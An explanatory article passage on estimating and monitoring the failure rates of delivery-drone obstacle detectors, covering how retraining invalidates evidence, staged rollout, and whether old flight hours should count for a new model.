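A miss that doesn't cause a crash may go unrecorded. If one miss in five causes a crash, there are on average about four other misses for each crash, but the operator can't use this ratio without evidence for the one-in-five figure.

A second sensor can supply some of the missing data. Suppose both sensors report $m$ obstacles, the camera alone reports $b$ and the lidar alone reports $c$. If the two miss obstacles independently, the estimated number that both missed is

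$$\hat u = \frac{b\,c}{m}.$$

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose both sensors report 9,899 obstacles, the camera alone reports 100 and the lidar alone reports one. The estimated number of obstacles missed by both is 0.01, so the camera appears to have missed one in 10,000. If there was also a wire that neither sensor could see, the estimate would be the same, but the camera would have missed two obstacles, twice its limit.

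Reviewing random footage avoids the independence assumption but takes far too long. At the illustrative limit of one miss per 100,000 flight hours, reviewers who watch 1% of the footage would find one miss every 10 million flight hours. Checking flights past obstacles whose positions are known is more efficient. The operator can survey a variety of wires near its regular routes, hang extra ones at its own sites, and count how often the detector reports each one in time.

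Late detections are also useful warnings. At 15 metres per second, the example drone must confirm an obstacle while it is still about 22.5 metres away to stop in time. If the drone confirms a wire only at 15 metres but passes safely because the wire is slightly to one side, the log contains a dangerously late detection that nobody on the ground would have noticed.

### How long a doubled failure rate stays hidden

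Suppose the example detector's crash rate doubles from the allowed 1e-5 per flight hour to 2e-5. The operator counts the crashes caused by missed obstacles over a fixed period and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold so that a detector at the allowed rate triggers the alarm no more than 5% of the time.

| Flight hours | Expected crashes at 1e-5 | At 2e-5 | Crashes needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm at 2e-5 |
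|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 39% |
| 910,000 | 9.1 | 18.2 | 15 | 80% |

It therefore takes about 910,000 flight hours to have an 80% chance of noticing the change. A fleet of 100 drones flying eight hours a day reaches that total in just over three years, and a fleet of 1,000 reaches it in about 16 weeks. In either case, the higher rate causes about nine extra crashes by then.

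The operator may want to check after every crash instead of waiting for a fixed date. Repeating the test in the table would raise too many false alarms, so it can calculate how much better the doubled rate explains the record. After $k$ crashes in $T$ hours, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$2^k\,e^{-T/100{,}000}.$$

Each crash doubles the ratio, and each 100,000 hours without one divides it by about 2.7. If the operator raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20, a detector with the allowed crash rate has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering it. At double that rate, the alarm comes after roughly 850,000 hours on average. The method therefore saves little time, but the 5% limit holds however often the operator checks.

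Total crash counts are much less sensitive. If the crash rate due to the detector doubles, the whole drone's rate rises only from 1e-4 to 1.1e-4 per hour, and it takes about 6.4 million flight hours to have an 80% chance of noticing. Investigators therefore need to examine each crash closely enough to assign a cause. Counting late detections can shorten the wait if they rise along with crashes. With 100 late detections for every crash, a doubling can be noticed in about 9,100 hours, or 11 days for the fleet of 100.

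Large changes are much easier to see. If the detector's rate rises a hundredfold, to 1e-3 per hour, the first crash comes after about 1,000 hours on average. At the allowed rate, the probability of a crash within 1,000 hours is only 1%, so a crash that early should be enough reason to ground the fleet while engineers investigate.

### What retraining invalidates

Retraining changes a network's parameters together, so it is hard to limit the effects to the images that prompted the retraining. The table applies when developers keep the same network design and computer.

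| Evidence | Status after retraining |
|---|---|
| Failure rates of motors, battery and computer | Still valid |
| Operating profile | Still valid |
| Execution time | Recheck the post-processing, since the number of candidate detections may change |
| Missed obstacles in tests and service | Describes the old network |
| Simulator's ability to predict misses | Recheck on surveyed obstacles |
| Monitor coverage and overlap with a second detector | Measure again |
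| Proofs, and margins for the flight version | Calculate again |

Developers can recover part of the lost evidence by replaying recorded encounters through the new network. If the recordings come from service logs, they mostly contain obstacles that the old network reported. The replay then shows how often the new network loses a detection, but not whether it finds the obstacles that the old one missed. In the worst case it misses all of those too, so

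$$q_{\text{new}} \le q_{\text{old}} + q_{\text{lost}},$$

where $q_{\text{lost}}$ is the chance that the old network reports an obstacle and the new one doesn't. If separate tests have shown that the illustrative detector's old miss probability was below 5e-5, replaying 60,000 independent encounters without a lost detection keeps the total within 1e-4. This takes about 20 hours of computing. Recordings of surveyed obstacles are better because they include the old network's misses.

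Developers must keep the replayed encounters out of the training data, even though training on the hardest ones would be useful. Replay isn't enough for a learned controller, which needs simulation or new flights.

Past accidents should become permanent regression tests. An obvious test after the Oregon crashes is to feed the software a false ground reading at 200 feet and check that the motors keep running. Some tests should combine hazards. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a test in which Amazon placed a cart in the delivery area while an employee flew another drone above an MK30. The test ended in a collision and substantial damage. Separate tests of ground obstacles and air traffic might not have revealed the problem.

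Regulators also expect evidence after a change. Under FAA rules for type-certificated aircraft, a change that appreciably affects reliability counts as major, and the applicant must show that the changed design still meets the requirements. Retraining an obstacle detector would probably count as major. Amazon flies the MK30 under an exemption. The FAA approved updates to the drone, including its altitude sensing, in March 2025, and commercial flights resumed in April.

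### Releasing an update in stages

Before deploying a new network, developers can run it in shadow mode, where it processes live images while the old network controls the drone. Running both causes no crashes if the computer has enough spare capacity. Reviewers then examine the encounters where the networks disagree, but this does not reveal obstacles that both miss.

The operator can then use the new version to fly a few drones. In this illustrative plan for a fleet of 100, each drone flies eight hours a day.

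| Stage | Flight hours | Expected crashes at 1e-5 per hour | At 1e-3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drones for 25 days | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 25 drones for 20 days | 4,000 | 0.04 | 4 |
| All drones for 30 days | 24,000 | 0.24 | 24 |

A version 100 times worse than allowed has less than a 1% chance of getting through the first two stages without a crash, but one only twice as bad as allowed has a 90% chance.

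Staging reduces the number of crashes that follow the first one while people work out what happened, but it doesn't reduce the number of flight hours before the first crash. If it takes a day to withdraw the bad version, the full fleet flies another 800 hours and has 0.8 further crashes on average, compared with 0.04 for five drones. The first group also has to visit the sites where the detector is most likely to fail. If all five drones deliver to open farmland, the release may pass both stages and then fail in town.

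### Should old flight hours count for a new model?

The practical case for counting earlier evidence is that most of the aircraft stays the same. Retraining a detector doesn't affect the motors or the weather, and a new network usually shares its design and most of its training data with the old one. Ignoring all earlier evidence would also discourage repairs. Suppose an update would halve the illustrative detector's miss rate. Keeping the old version in service for another 300,000 hours while testers start again from zero would cause 1.5 more crashes on average than switching immediately.

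The Oregon crashes are the best argument for caution, because the earlier flights provided no protection against a fault that came with an update. Old hours may also come from another aircraft or a different kind of route, as the change in Zipline's average distance suggests. A company can also easily keep the hours but drop the failures. For example, if a detector has caused three crashes in 300,000 hours and developers retrain it to fix the cause, they may call those crashes irrelevant to the new version while still advertising the hours. An assessor should either count both the hours and the crashes or exclude both.

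Hours flown before an update are strong evidence for the reliability of unchanged hardware but weak evidence for that of a retrained detector, so an assessor should credit them separately for each component. For the detector, replayed encounters should count for more than accumulated hours because they test the new network directly. Conservative Bayesian inference can then account for doubt about whether the update made the detector worse. This requires a company to publish its hours, encounters and failures by aircraft model, software version and operating condition instead of as a single lifetime total.
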